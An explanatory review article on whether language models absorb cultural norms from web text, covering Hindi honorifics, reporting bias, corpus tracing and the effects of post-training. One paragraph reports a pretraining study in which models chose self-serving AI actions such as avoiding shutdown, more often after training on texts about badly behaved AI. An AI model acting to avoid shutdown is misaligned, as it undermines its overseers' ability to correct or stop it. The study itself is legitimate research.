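# Do language models learn cultural norms from web text? Comparing their output with Wikipedia and other human writing

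## Norms, reference corpora and what a model could learn

A language model is a computer program that produces text after training on a very large amount of human writing. That writing follows social norms that its authors rarely state, and researchers want to know whether models learn them. In Hindi, for example, a writer who wants to say "She is a doctor" has to choose between *vah doctor hai*, with a singular pronoun and verb, and *ve doctor hain*, with plural ones. The plural forms mark respect for the woman, even though she is one person, and the singular forms do not. No version of the sentence avoids the choice. Pronoun and verb forms that mark respect for the person spoken of are called honorific forms.

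Hindi verb forms show whether the writer is honouring the person described, so everyone who writes biographies in Hindi, including Wikipedia's volunteers, follows some norm about whom to honour. An English writer can avoid the choice by leaving out a title such as "Dr". Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (2025), who compare Hindi and Bengali Wikipedia with the output of six models, point out that Wikipedia's editorial guidelines contain no clear standard for honorifics in such languages. A model that writes a Hindi biography also has to choose a form, which raises the questions of where its choice comes from and how far a resemblance to the editors' choice can count as evidence about Hindi speakers.

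### What counts as a norm

A norm is a shared expectation in a group about how to behave, speak or write. In *The Grammar of Society*, Bicchieri argues that a norm is more than a recurrent pattern of behaviour, because it depends on what people believe about one another. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, for example, but this isn't a norm in that sense because they would do it whatever their neighbours did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out the two beliefs in Bicchieri's account: that enough people in the group conform (an empirical expectation), and that enough of them expect one to conform as well (a normative expectation), perhaps with some penalty for those who don't. People who hold both beliefs prefer to conform, and they might stop if the beliefs changed.

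This is a problem for anyone who works from text, because text records behaviour. Counting Hindi verb endings can show which ending is usual, but not whether readers would object to the other. Prohibitions are even harder to study. Bicchieri's examples include the rule against staring at people one passes in the street, which no code contains and which newcomers to a country learn by trial and error. When such a rule works, the forbidden act is rare, and its absence from daily life or from a corpus is not enough on its own to show whether a norm forbids it or people simply don't want to do it.

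Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for rules that often conflict with a person's own interest. She treats etiquette as a convention, which people follow mainly because they want to do as others do. The broad sense of "norm" used above covers both social norms and conventions.

Psychologists also distinguish descriptive norms, which are what most members of a group do, from injunctive norms, which are what they approve or disapprove of. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, showed how much the two can differ. They put handbills under the windscreen wipers of cars in a hospital parking garage and secretly watched what 139 returning visitors did with them. The researchers sometimes covered the garage floor with litter beforehand and sometimes cleaned it. People widely disapprove of littering, so the injunctive norm was the same in both conditions,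 but 41% of visitors dropped the handbill in the littered garage and 11% in the clean one. Among visitors who had just seen a stranger drop a handbill, which drew their attention to the floor, the figures were 54% and 6%.

"Do people drop litter here?" and "Is it acceptable to drop litter here?" can have different correct answers. A researcher who asks a model one of these questions cannot check its answer against data about the other.

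An implicit norm is one that people follow although no written rule states it, such as the choice between *hai* and *hain* in a Wikipedia biography. Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view is a codified norm, with a policy page and warning tags for articles that breach it. Writing a norm down does not guarantee that people absorb it. In *Mind Your POV*, Pavalanathan, Han and Eisenstein (2018) studied the revision histories of nearly 7,500 English Wikipedia articles whose neutrality editors had disputed. After an editor tagged an article, its share of biased wording fell. But editors whose sentences others had corrected showed no significant change in their writing on most of the word lists that the researchers used to detect bias.

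### Models and the text behind them

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model has to predict each next piece of text in a very large corpus taken mostly from the web. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next piece slightly more probable. Nobody labels the norms in this text, so the model learns to predict the honorific verb ending in a Hindi sentence about a doctor in the same way as any other piece of text. Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) stress in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* that the model receives the text as a single unattributed stream, although many people wrote it for different readers.

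A base model has been through pretraining but no later training. It continues text, so given the first half of a biography, it produces a second half. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions by training it further on example answers and on feedback about which answers are better. The chatbots that most people use have been through this stage, so their output also reflects the developers' preferences, which makes it harder to infer what they learned from the web. Liu and colleagues suspect that the safeguards developers add to suppress stereotypes mask what a model learned in pretraining rather than remove it.

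A reference corpus is a body of human-written text against which researchers compare model output. Wikipedia is an obvious candidate, since it is free, exists in many languages and keeps earlier versions of its articles. But a study can use Wikipedia without making it the reference. Liu and colleagues took the plots of 80 films from English Wikipedia, 20 each from China, India, Iran and the United States, and asked both a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and people from those countries to write down the norms each plot suggested. The people's answers were the reference, and Wikipedia only supplied the plots.

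### Norm prediction and norm use

Norm prediction is a model's answer to a question about what a group does or approves of. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested such predictions for everyday norms, which they observe are largely unwritten. They asked four models to estimate the average rating that people in each of 90 societies would give to 150 scenarios, made up of 15 everyday behaviours in 10 situations each. They then checked the estimates against a survey of more than 25,000 people.

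Norm use is the norm that a model's own text follows when the prompt does not ask about norms. A model can predict a norm correctly and still not follow it. For example, it might correctly answer that Hindi writers use the plural for a respected doctor, but then write the singular *vah doctor hai* when asked for a three-sentence biography of a doctor. A model might also produce the right endings throughout while giving a muddled account of them, just as fluent speakers often follow rules of grammar that they could not state.

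*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) measured a gap of roughly this sort with 9,261 short scenarios from 75 countries. In one scenario, set in Indonesia, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the question is what the host should do with it. The documented custom is to set the gift aside and open it later. In one version of the test, the model chose between two answers. In the other, it wrote its own advice, and two other models judged whether that advice matched the custom. When the country was named, the three tested models chose the documented behaviour in 75.6% to 87.3% of cases, but their written advice matched it in only 58.2% to 74.5%.

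Some of the gap between the two-option and free-text scores comes from the format. Random guessing would get half of the two-option questions right, but it gives no such baseline for free text. The models also chose correctly 69.9% to 77.8% of the time when the prompt named no country, so a good part of the higher score needed no knowledge of the particular place. The free-text advice isn't strictly a case of norm use either, because a question about what the host *should* do is already a question about a norm. A stricter test would ask for a short story set at an Indonesian birthday party and look at what the characters do with the present.

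In the purer test, the story might never mention the gift again, and so might not show whether the model follows the norm. In *CultureForest* (2026), a test of how models reason with cultural norms, open-ended answers generally broke the norm in less than 1% of cases, but neutral answers, which neither followed nor broke it, often made up more than 40% of the output of smaller models. A low rate of violations is therefore weak evidence that a model follows a norm if it can avoid the subject. Honorifics are useful for this kind of research largely because a model writing "She is a doctor" in a language whose grammar marks respect has to choose a form, so it cannot give a neutral answer.

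### Four things that studies compare

Claims about models and norms usually link two of the following four things. It is easy to measure one link and report another.

| | In the Hindi case | How researchers get at it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | All the Hindi that the model met in training | Often only indirectly, since many developers keep it private |
| Reference corpus | Biographies on Hindi Wikipedia | Download the articles and count the forms |
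| Model output | Biographies that the model writes on request | Prompt the model and count the forms |
| Community practice | What Hindi speakers say, write and accept from one another | Surveys, interviews and observation |

The training text and the reference corpus overlap because developers commonly include Wikipedia in pretraining, but Wikipedia is only part of the training text. If a model's biographies match those on Hindi Wikipedia, the model may have learned the norm from those articles or equally from newspapers and other sites that follow it, and the match would look the same in either case.

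A reference corpus also differs from community practice, which includes things people never write down. Wikipedia's editors are a small, self-selected group who write in an encyclopedic style, and writers of every kind tend to leave out what is ordinary, which is known as reporting bias. Editing makes the difference larger. In the neutrality study by Pavalanathan and colleagues, the articles improved but the corrected editors mostly kept their habits, so someone counting words in the finished articles would wrongly conclude that those editors had become more restrained.

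Other records of a community also have limits. Arif and colleagues drew their documented customs from the Cultural Atlas, a website that profiles the customs of each country, and they acknowledge that people within a country vary. A model that scores well on their test agrees with the Atlas but may not agree with Indonesians. A survey such as the one Eriksson and colleagues used comes closer to measuring what people approve of, but it collects ratings of written scenarios, and the parking garage example shows that what people do can differ greatly from what they approve of.

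Post-training and the wording of the prompt also affect every answer a model gives, so its output is not simply a sample of the training text.

### What "learned implicitly from web data" would have to mean

The claim that models learn norms implicitly from web data is so vague that almost any result is consistent with it. To be testable, it must be specific on three points.

To show that it has learned a norm, a model must follow the norm without being told it. A prompt that states the rule or gives examples to copy tests only whether the model follows the prompt, which models do very readily. When Arif and colleagues added a true statement of the custom to a prompt that named the country, the model's free-form advice matched the custom in 92.6% to 95.5% of cases. When they added a false statement instead, the match fell to between 16.2% and 42.9%, far below the level reached when the prompt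 only named the country. Even a hint at the expected form could therefore produce output that looks like a learned norm.

The model must also follow the norm in cases that it cannot have memorised. Asked for a biography of a famous physicist, it may reproduce an article from its training text, including the verb endings, and a good match would then show only that it recalled the article. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore used made-up names. The model has no article to recall about a person who does not exist, so it has to apply whatever it picked up from other people's biographies.

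Testing a model with new wording is a weaker safeguard than testing it on new cases. The gift-opening scenario was new, but a public web page describes the custom behind it, and a model trained on that page may have learned the custom as a stated rule, which would be learning from web data but not implicit learning. The same problem arises in Hindi, because grammars for learners explain the respectful plural. These grammars are less likely to report how often writers use it for a film star or a convicted criminal, so matching those frequencies is better evidence of implicit learning than simply being able to produce the form.

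Lastly, the tendency must come from the training text. A model might favour honorific forms because the people who rated its answers in post-training liked politeness, and its output could then resemble Wikipedia by coincidence. The most direct check is to change the pretraining text and see whether the tendency changes too, but few researchers have the means to do this for a large model. Comparing an assistant with its base model takes far fewer resources. If the base model already shows the tendency, post-training did not create it. Outsiders who test a commercial assistant through its public interface usually can't do either. They can withhold the rule from the model and use invented names, but their only evidence of where the tendency came from is the resemblance between output and corpus.

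## How pretraining on web text can teach a norm

A model can learn when to use the respectful Hindi verb form from text that never states a rule about it. Pretraining pushes the model to match how often writers use each form in each kind of sentence. If writers use the respectful form more often for elders than for children, the model learns to predict it more often for elders too.

### From word counts to a tendency

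At every point in a text, the model gives each possible next piece a probability. The pieces are words or parts of words, and engineers call them tokens. The training procedure looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and computes a penalty called the loss:

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, xₜ is the token at position t, and p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model assigns to that token given the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, the loss at a position is 0.11 if the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave it 0.1. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average loss.

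Suppose a corpus contains 2,000 sentences of the form "[name] *ghar par hai*" or "[name] *ghar par hain*", both of which mean that the person is at home. The subject is a name, so only the last word marks respect. Half the sentences are about people over 60 and half about children, and the preceding text makes clear which. These counts are invented:

| Person | *hain* (respectful) | *hai* (plain) | Share of *hain* |
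|---|---|---|---|
| Elder | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Child | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| All | 1,100 | 900 | 55% |

A model that ignored age would do best by giving *hain* a probability of 0.55 every time, for an average loss of 0.69 on the last word. A model that gave it 0.9 for elders and 0.2 for children would reduce the loss to 0.41. Training therefore favours a model that tracks age, even though the corpus contains no statement that age affects verbs.

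The model learns a tendency rather than a rule. For the elders, the loss is −0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q), where q is the probability of *hain*, and it is lowest at q = 0.9. A model that treated the pattern as nearly a rule, with q = 0.99, would have a higher loss (0.47 against 0.33), because the hundred exceptions would add much more to it.

Real corpora contain such patterns. Mukherjee and colleagues found that respectful forms on Wikipedia were more common for people over 60 (regression coefficients of 0.92 in Bengali and 0.30 in Hindi) and less common for those under 18 (−0.61 in Bengali and −0.84 in Hindi).

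Even a model that has learned the frequencies perfectly may not reproduce them in its output. If the software that runs it picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities, elders in the example get *hain* 90% of the time and children 20%. If the software always picks the most probable word, the figures become 100% and 0%. The 70-point gap in the corpus becomes a 100-point gap in the output, and someone who saw only the output might conclude that the model had learned an exaggerated norm.

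Matching frequencies can also teach a model what writers avoid. English speakers accept "The editor was defenestrated by the writer" but reject "One hour was lasted by the meeting", though most of them have probably never heard either. Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, trained a model on 100 million words of English and found that its preferences for 28 verbs correlated with people's ratings at 0.9. One likely reason is that *last* is common in the active voice, so writers had many chances to use it in the passive and didn't. *Defenestrate* is rare in any form, so the absence of its passive is weak evidence that writers avoid it. A model could learn in the same way that Hindi writers avoid *hai* for a revered poet, though the training loss doesn't measure how readers would react if someone used it.

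### Memorising a passage and learning a pattern

A model can also produce the right verb because it has memorised the sentence. *Pythia* (2023), a study of models with public training data, uses a common definition of memorising, which is that the model, given 32 tokens from a training document, produces the next 32 exactly.

Memorising a passage and learning a pattern both reduce the loss. Storing one biography helps the model predict that biography and its copies, whereas tracking age and fame helps with every biography in the corpus, including those it saw only once and did not store. The model uses the same internal numbers for all of these texts, so adjusting them after a sentence about a retired judge also shifts the prediction for a retired teacher. This lets the model apply the pattern to someone it has never read about.

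To tell the two apart, a researcher could prompt the model with a famous elderly physicist, an invented physicist of the same age and standing, and the same description without a name. If the respectful form appeared only for the famous physicist, recall would be the more likely explanation. Mukherjee and colleagues ran their prompts both with and without a name, to see whether a name that might belong to a real person changed which form the models chose. In their translation task, each model translated its own English paragraph, which kept Wikipedia's wording out of the prompt.

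An invented name can still suggest a person's sex, religion, region and generation, all of which may affect how much respect the person is shown. Since Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, the name may well belong to a real person. It is therefore safer to use many names for each description and, where the training text is public, to search it for those names.

### What writers leave out

Honorifics are well suited to learning from text, since every sentence of a Hindi biography follows some norm of respect. But a norm about behaviour gets into the corpus only if somebody writes about the behaviour. Hardly anyone mentions, for example, that most people in a lift stand facing the door.

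This is reporting bias. It arises because speakers, as the philosopher Paul Grice observed, try to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. The more completely people follow a norm, the less there is to report. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 lift passengers face the door and ten face the back wall, and that writers mention one of the 990 and five of the ten. In the resulting text, five passengers out of six face the wall. A model that matched this text perfectly would present facing the wall as the norm.

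Colours are a convenient way to measure the problem in language models because the truth is easy to find out. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) noted in *The World of an Octopus* that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in a large collection of digitised books. They asked crowdworkers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours, and compared the answers with word counts and with the predictions of models such as GPT-2. Writers mentioned colour less often when it was obvious. In the books, a colour word came before the name of an object with one typical colour, such as a carrot, 5.6% of the time, compared with 20.3% for objects that can be any colour, such as a shirt.

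The small models of the time had learned the distortion, and the colours they gave correlated more strongly with the text than with people's answers. For objects with one typical colour, picking the most frequent colour word in the books gave the right answer 43.9% of the time, and none of the three best text-only models beat that. Using Wikipedia instead of the books gave the right answer 25.3% of the time.

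A year later, larger models gave the opposite result. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested models with up to 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on the same objects. On single-colour objects, the largest version of GPT-3 scored 82.3% and Google's largest PaLM model 80.8%. As GPT-3 grew, its correlation with human judgments rose from 0.25 to 0.62, while its correlation with the book counts levelled off just under 0.6.

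Those scores come from prompts that included five solved examples. Without examples, GPT-3 got 71.2% and PaLM 53.0%, which is lower but still better than the word counts. Those counts also came from books, which were only a stand-in for the models' training text. Liu and colleagues suggest that a large model may have memorized longer passages that give an object's usual colour, or may have learned what words like "most" imply. In either case, the information was in the text. Reporting bias makes ordinary facts rare in writing, but a large enough model may need only a few plain statements to learn them. The same could hold for norms, since advice columns, children's books and guides for immigrants explain many that adults never mention to one another. Norms that these sources also leave out would be harder to learn.

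Newer work on models that handle both images and text suggests that colour was an easy test. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) examines four things that people tend to omit from captions: where objects are relative to each other, what happened before or after, how many objects there are, and what is absent. It estimates that in one web-scale collection only about 0.1% of captions really express a spatial relation, while 3.2% contain the word "black". On tests of these four skills, open-source models scored on average 54 points below people. More data, larger models and captions translated from other languages did not close the gap, but training on descriptions from annotators asked for the missing information helped.

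Kamath and colleagues also explain why colour is easier. Black looks much the same on a shoe and on a horse, so a model can apply the colour to an object it has rarely seen described as black, but "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam". Many norms resemble the harder cases. The Indonesian custom of opening a present after the party, for example, involves timing and something the host does *not* do. However, captions are a special kind of writing, and the comparison with norms is an analogy, not a measurement.

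Text-only models show a related weakness with everyday events. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested five models, which had been pretrained but not trained further, on 1,215 pairs of sentences, one plausible and one implausible. The models almost always scored a teacher buying a laptop as more likely than a laptop buying a teacher. They were less consistent in scoring a nanny tutoring a boy above a boy tutoring a nanny, which is unlikely but possible. Breaches of norms are also nearly always possible, so recognising them requires telling likely events from unlikely ones, which these models did less reliably than ruling out impossible ones. The five models are small and old by current standards, and the colour results are another reason not to assume that newer models share the weakness.

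### Tracing cultural output to the training text

Most of these comparisons use a corpus that only resembles the training text. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) searches the actual training corpus of OLMo-7B, Dolma, which the model's developers published. For each of 110 cultures, the researchers had the model complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", 300 times for food and 300 times for clothing. Their method, MEMOed, then checks whether the corpus links each food or garment to the culture.

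A document counts as evidence for a link between Japan and miso soup if both appear within 2,048 tokens of each other, the length of text that the model reads at once, and if the document names Japan at least as often as all other cultures combined. If it names Japan less often than that, but at least half as often as the others, it counts only when the two terms lie within two sentences of each other. The contribution score for Japan is then

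number of documents that count as evidence ÷ number of documents that mention miso soup.

MEMOed compares this score across all the cultures for which the model produced miso soup. If Japan's score is at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average, miso soup is a "memorised" symbol of Japan. The word here means a strong association and not a stored passage. The threshold also has an odd gap. Among n values, none can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations above the average, so a dish that the model produced for six or seven cultures can never qualify, however firmly the corpus ties it to one of them. (Dishes produced for five or fewer cultures have a separate rule.)

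By this measure, 46% of the different foods and 26% of the different garments were memorised symbols of some culture. Of the 110 cultures, 97 had at least one memorised food, but only 45 had a memorised garment. Cultures that appear in more documents had more memorised symbols, with rank correlations of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. But these symbols made up only 4.12% of the model's food responses and 0.76% of its clothing responses. Items that the model produced for at least half of all cultures, such as chicken or T-shirts, made up 79.2% of food responses and 91.1% of clothing responses.

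Li and colleagues regard such generic answers as undesirable because they say nothing distinctive about a culture. But they may describe what people do more accurately. A Japanese neighbour on an ordinary day is far more likely to be wearing a T-shirt than a kimono, and the strong link between kimonos and Japan in web text is partly due to reporting bias. Still, the model's generic answers may not come from knowledge of what Japanese people wear. Nearly all the generic garments were at least 1,000 times as frequent in the corpus as the memorised ones, so the model may just be producing common words.

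*On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025), the other main attempt to trace cultural output, suggests that frequency doesn't always help. It introduces CAMeL-2, a set of 58,086 names, places, dishes and other items from Arab and Western culture, and 367 passages to put them in, all in both Arabic and English. In one test, a model had to pick out the item from the passage. In Arabic, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 identified 95.6% of Western places but 80.7% of Arab ones. In English the gap almost vanished (99.9% against 98.6%). The Arabic results varied by category, and the model did slightly better on Arab drinks and authors than on Western ones.

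Models did best on items that occur between about 1,000 and 100,000 times in a large web corpus, and accuracy in Arabic fell steeply for items that occur more than a million times. A shortage of text about Arab places therefore does not fully explain the errors. Many of the most frequent items are ordinary words with a second meaning, such as the dish *makloube*, whose name also means "flipped". Even models of about 70 billion parameters barely reached 70% accuracy on very frequent Arab places whose names have other meanings, while most models came close to 90% on those whose names do not. Accuracy also fell for names that look like common words in Persian, Urdu or other languages written in Arabic script, and for names that the model processes as a single token.

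The corpus in this study again stands in for the training text. The bilingual design helps because the item and the passage stay the same while the language changes. But the models were also trained on different amounts of English and Arabic text, so the comparison can't completely isolate the effect of double meanings.

In Hindi, *hain* is both the respectful "is" and the ordinary "are", so researchers can learn little about respect by counting it across a corpus unless they first separate the two uses. A model also has to separate them to learn the respectful use.

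Both studies are about associations more than norms. Knowing that biryani goes with India, or that a word in a sentence is the name of a town, is different from knowing whether a guest should accept a second helping. Studies of morality come closer to norms but have their own limits. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, found that base models from the OLMo family develop distinct internal representations of six moral themes, such as care and loyalty, early in pretraining. This means some moral learning happens before any post-training, but the test used only 40 pairs of sentences per theme and measured whether the model could tell the themes apart, not whether it knew what any group approves of. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) matched phrases in a model's moral reasoning to its training text, but warns that the matches may reflect the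 style of the reasoning rather than the source of the moral knowledge.

Tracing of this kind can show that the training text contained a pattern like the one in the output. It can also show how the output varies, across many cultures or words, with their frequency in that text. It can't rule out a common cause, because cultures that web writers mention often also tend to have more recipes, films and restaurants described in English, and the model could have learned from any of these.

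### Changing the text to show cause

A crude way to test whether training text causes a norm is to train a model on a very different body of text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on Polish text from before 1918. Given a period headline about "the Jewish question", the smaller of two models continued with the hostile stereotype of the Jewish tavern-keeper that was common in print at the time. This is only one sample, and the prompt named the topic. Still, prompting alone may not be enough to make a present-day model write as people did in such a period. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, 2025) reports that giving a contemporary model examples of old prose did not make its output consistent with the style of the period. However, a corpus from before 1918 differs from today's web in many ways, so this test can't show which difference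 produced a given attitude.

*Pythia* reports a much more tightly controlled experiment. It reran the last 7% of each model's pretraining from a saved copy, using the same text in the same order but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. The models then made fewer stereotyped guesses about which pronoun went with which occupation, and the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, switched to favouring the less stereotyped pronoun. Since only the pronouns had changed, they must have caused the difference.

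Experiments on grammar show how precisely researchers can separate causes. Leong and Linzen cut the number of passive sentences with a particular verb from the training text, or changed what kinds of things the verb applied to, and then retrained their model. They also added an invented verb and controlled every sentence it appeared in. Frequency and meaning each made a difference, but together they did not explain everything.

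Extra examples of a common form may shift a language model's preference more than extra examples of a rare one. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) compares two ways of saying the same thing, as in "gave the book to her" and "gave her the book", for verbs that usually take the first. Tripling how often the usual form appeared in further training shifted the model's preference by 0.73, while tripling the unusual form shifted it by 0.29 the other way. If the model simply matched frequencies, the two shifts should be about equal. If norms work the same way, a model could prefer a well-established form of address more strongly than that form's share of the corpus suggests.

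Two experiments come closer to social norms. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models from scratch, varying only the text about AI systems. The models then chose between two actions for an AI assistant, one of which served the AI's own ends, such as avoiding shutdown. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the self-serving action 45% of the time. Adding documents about well-behaved AI, at about 1% of the training text, cut this to 9%, while adding documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%. The good examples also had a large effect on questions the added documents did not cover, while the bad ones had none. Descriptions of how a kind of agent behaves can therefore shape what a model does in that role.

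Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, gave a finished model further training, which is cheaper than pretraining one. They wrote sets of documents about the same 1,625 situations in which people use chatbots, and changed only the motive ascribed to the users. The trained copies then played a game in which the model could send some of 10 dollars to another player, who might return part of it. The copy trained on documents about exploitative users generally predicted a smaller return and sent less than the copy trained on documents about helpful ones. The documents had changed an expectation about how other people behave, which is one of the two beliefs in Bicchieri's account of norms. But behaviour did not always change in line with belief. With strangers, the copy trained on exploitative users still sent more than the original model, even though its answers to a questionnaire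 showed less trust than those of the other trained copies.

None of these experiments altered a cultural norm such as respect for elders. One that did could train three copies of a small model on a Hindi corpus. The first copy would train on the original text. The second would train on the same documents in the same order, but edited so that children received the respectful verb as often as elders do in the original, and elders as rarely as children do. In the third copy's text, both groups would receive it equally often. This editing would be harder than swapping English pronouns, because the respectful *hain* is also the ordinary plural, and a program would have to leave the plural uses unchanged. Before any post-training, the researchers would ask each copy for biographies of invented people and count the respectful verbs.

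If the second copy honoured invented children over invented elders, the verbs in the text would be the cause. If it still honoured the elders, the tendency would have to come from something the editing left unchanged, such as grammar lessons that state the rule or stories in which the young defer to the old.

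## What later training does to norms learned in pretraining

Post-training changes how often a model uses the forms it learned in pretraining, so an assistant's writing does not directly reflect web text. This can happen even if no developer has thought about honorifics. Post-training usually has two stages, which affect learned norms differently.

### How post-training changes the probabilities

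In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good responses, written by people or by other models, and train the model to predict the responses. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but it is computed only on the response tokens. If nearly all the Hindi examples use the respectful *hain*, the model learns to use it nearly always, regardless of how often writers on the web use it.

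In preference training, people or other models compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The classic version is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A separate model learns from the comparisons to give any response a score, called the reward. Training then raises the assistant's average reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. A common shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), aims at the same result but adjusts the assistant on the pairs themselves, without a reward model. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the probabilities that ideal training of this kind would reach:

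p_new(y | x) = p_old(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here p_old is the starting model's probability of response y to prompt x, r is the reward, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Z(x) makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The invented model gives *hain* a probability of 90% for elders and 20% for children. Suppose that raters like polite language, so that β times the extra reward for *hain* is 2 for both groups. The formula then multiplies the odds of *hain* by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability to 98.5% for elders and 65% for children. The gap shrinks from 70 points to 34, so a researcher who saw only the assistant would underestimate how much age mattered in the corpus.

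After later training, the odds of *hain* are still 36 times as high for elders as for children, because the training multiplied both odds by the same factor. Comparing odds may therefore be safer than comparing percentages, but only if raters value politeness equally for elders and children, which an outsider can't check.

### Comparing base models with their assistants

Outsiders can study the effect of post-training when a developer releases both a base model and the assistant made from it. They ask both models the same questions and attribute the difference in answers to post-training. Some developers, including the makers of OLMo, also release the version from after supervised fine-tuning, so researchers can see at which stage a change occurred. The main difficulty is that a base model continues text and may not answer a question at all, so researchers often have to give it a different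 prompt from the assistant's.

*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) applied this method to CROQ, a set of 1,320 open questions about culture translated into 24 languages. The questions name no country. For example, one is about what values shape family life "in region/place", and the prompt includes an instruction to choose the place. Another model then lists the countries each answer mentions. About two-thirds of the time, the eight assistants tested chose a country where the language of the question is official. Otherwise they most often chose Japan or the United States.

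The comparison with base models used only the English questions. The researchers measured how evenly each model spread its mentions with normalised entropy, which is 0 if they all go to one country and 1 if every country named gets the same number. A selection of the results:

| Model | Entropy: base | After supervised fine-tuning | Assistant | Countries named: base | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
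| OLMo-2-7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 102 | 158 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 88 | 161 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.81 | – | 0.63 | 91 | 160 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.77 | – | 0.73 | 80 | 154 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.70 | – | 0.71 | 95 | 136 |

In OLMo-2-7B, nearly all the change happened during supervised fine-tuning, when mentions of the United States rose from 97 to 520. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that the concentration arises in post-training. Entropy rose slightly in Gemma-2-9B, although they write that it fell in all models.

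Most of the assistants also named more countries than their base models, which makes their scores harder to compare. Normalised entropy is usually the plain entropy divided by its largest possible value for the number of countries named, so a few stray mentions of new countries can lower it. If the researchers calculated it this way, we can undo the division and compare the plain entropy instead. By that measure, OLMo-2-7B's mentions still became more concentrated, going from as varied as an even spread over about 49 countries to as varied as an even spread over about 26. Gemma-2-27B's went from about 29 to about 40, so they became more varied even though its score fell.

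The prompts also differed, since the base models' prompt included worked examples, two of which named a country, while the assistants' prompt contained only the question. The researchers discarded answers that repeated the example countries, and the base version of OLMo-3-7B gave no usable answer to 608 of the 1,320 questions. When the researchers gave three of the assistants the base models' prompt, Japan and the United States remained prominent in the answers, so the prompt probably doesn't explain the whole difference between base models and assistants.

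The models also differed more than the averages suggest. In the eight pairs outside the OLMo family, mentions of Japan always rose, but mentions of the United States rose in four pairs and fell in four. In all three Qwen models, which are made by the Chinese company Alibaba, mentions of China rose after tuning, from 32 to 310 in the smallest. Each developer's post-training data may therefore matter as much as anything the assistants have in common.

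A model can name a country without following its norms. If it answers a question about etiquette by describing Japan, it may get Japanese manners wrong, and it may not adopt them in its own writing.

### Models that move in opposite directions

Tests that use scenarios come closer to measuring norms, and in these tests post-training has no consistent effect. Shin, Song and colleagues (2025) wrote 13,914 short stories for *ROLECONFLICTBENCH* with the help of GPT-4.1. In each story, the narrator has two roles with conflicting demands. For example, a researcher with a deadline learns that their child has a high fever. The model must choose which role should come first. The stories cover 65 roles and vary how urgent each demand is. In a sample of 300 stories, human judges agreed with the urgency labels 98% of the time.

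A model scores 0 if it always favours the more urgent role and splits ties evenly, and 125 if it ranks the roles in a fixed order and ignores urgency. Qwen3-30B scored 75.24 as a base model, 79.53 after supervised fine-tuning and 82.82 as a finished assistant, so post-training made it less responsive to urgency. OLMo2-32B became more responsive, going from 85.63 to 78.39 and then 79.27. Its preference for family roles also fell, from 56.9% in the base model to 42.9% after tuning, on an index that divides 100% among five areas of life. Shin and colleagues point out that a lower score isn't necessarily better, because in some cultures a duty to one's parents may rightly outweigh a more urgent demand.

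*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) found a similar split between models when a local custom conflicted with a personal preference. In one scenario, a guest in India can either start eating while the food is hot or wait for the host to begin. Tuning made Llama much more likely to allow the preference and Qwen slightly more likely, but it made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the custom. A researcher therefore can't measure the effect of post-training on one model and subtract it from another model's results.

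Post-training can also reduce how much disagreement a model portrays within a society. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave models descriptions of particular World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries, including their age, religion and general outlook, and asked the models to answer six of the survey's questions as those people. Ziaei then divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the real answers. The ratio was 1.22 for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and 0.59 after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of turning it into the assistant Tulu 3. Later stages hardly changed the ratio, which ended at 0.60. The base model's ratio was similar for the five Western countries (1.21) and the other seven (1.22). After supervised fine-tuning, it was 0.81 for the Western countries and 0.43 for the others.

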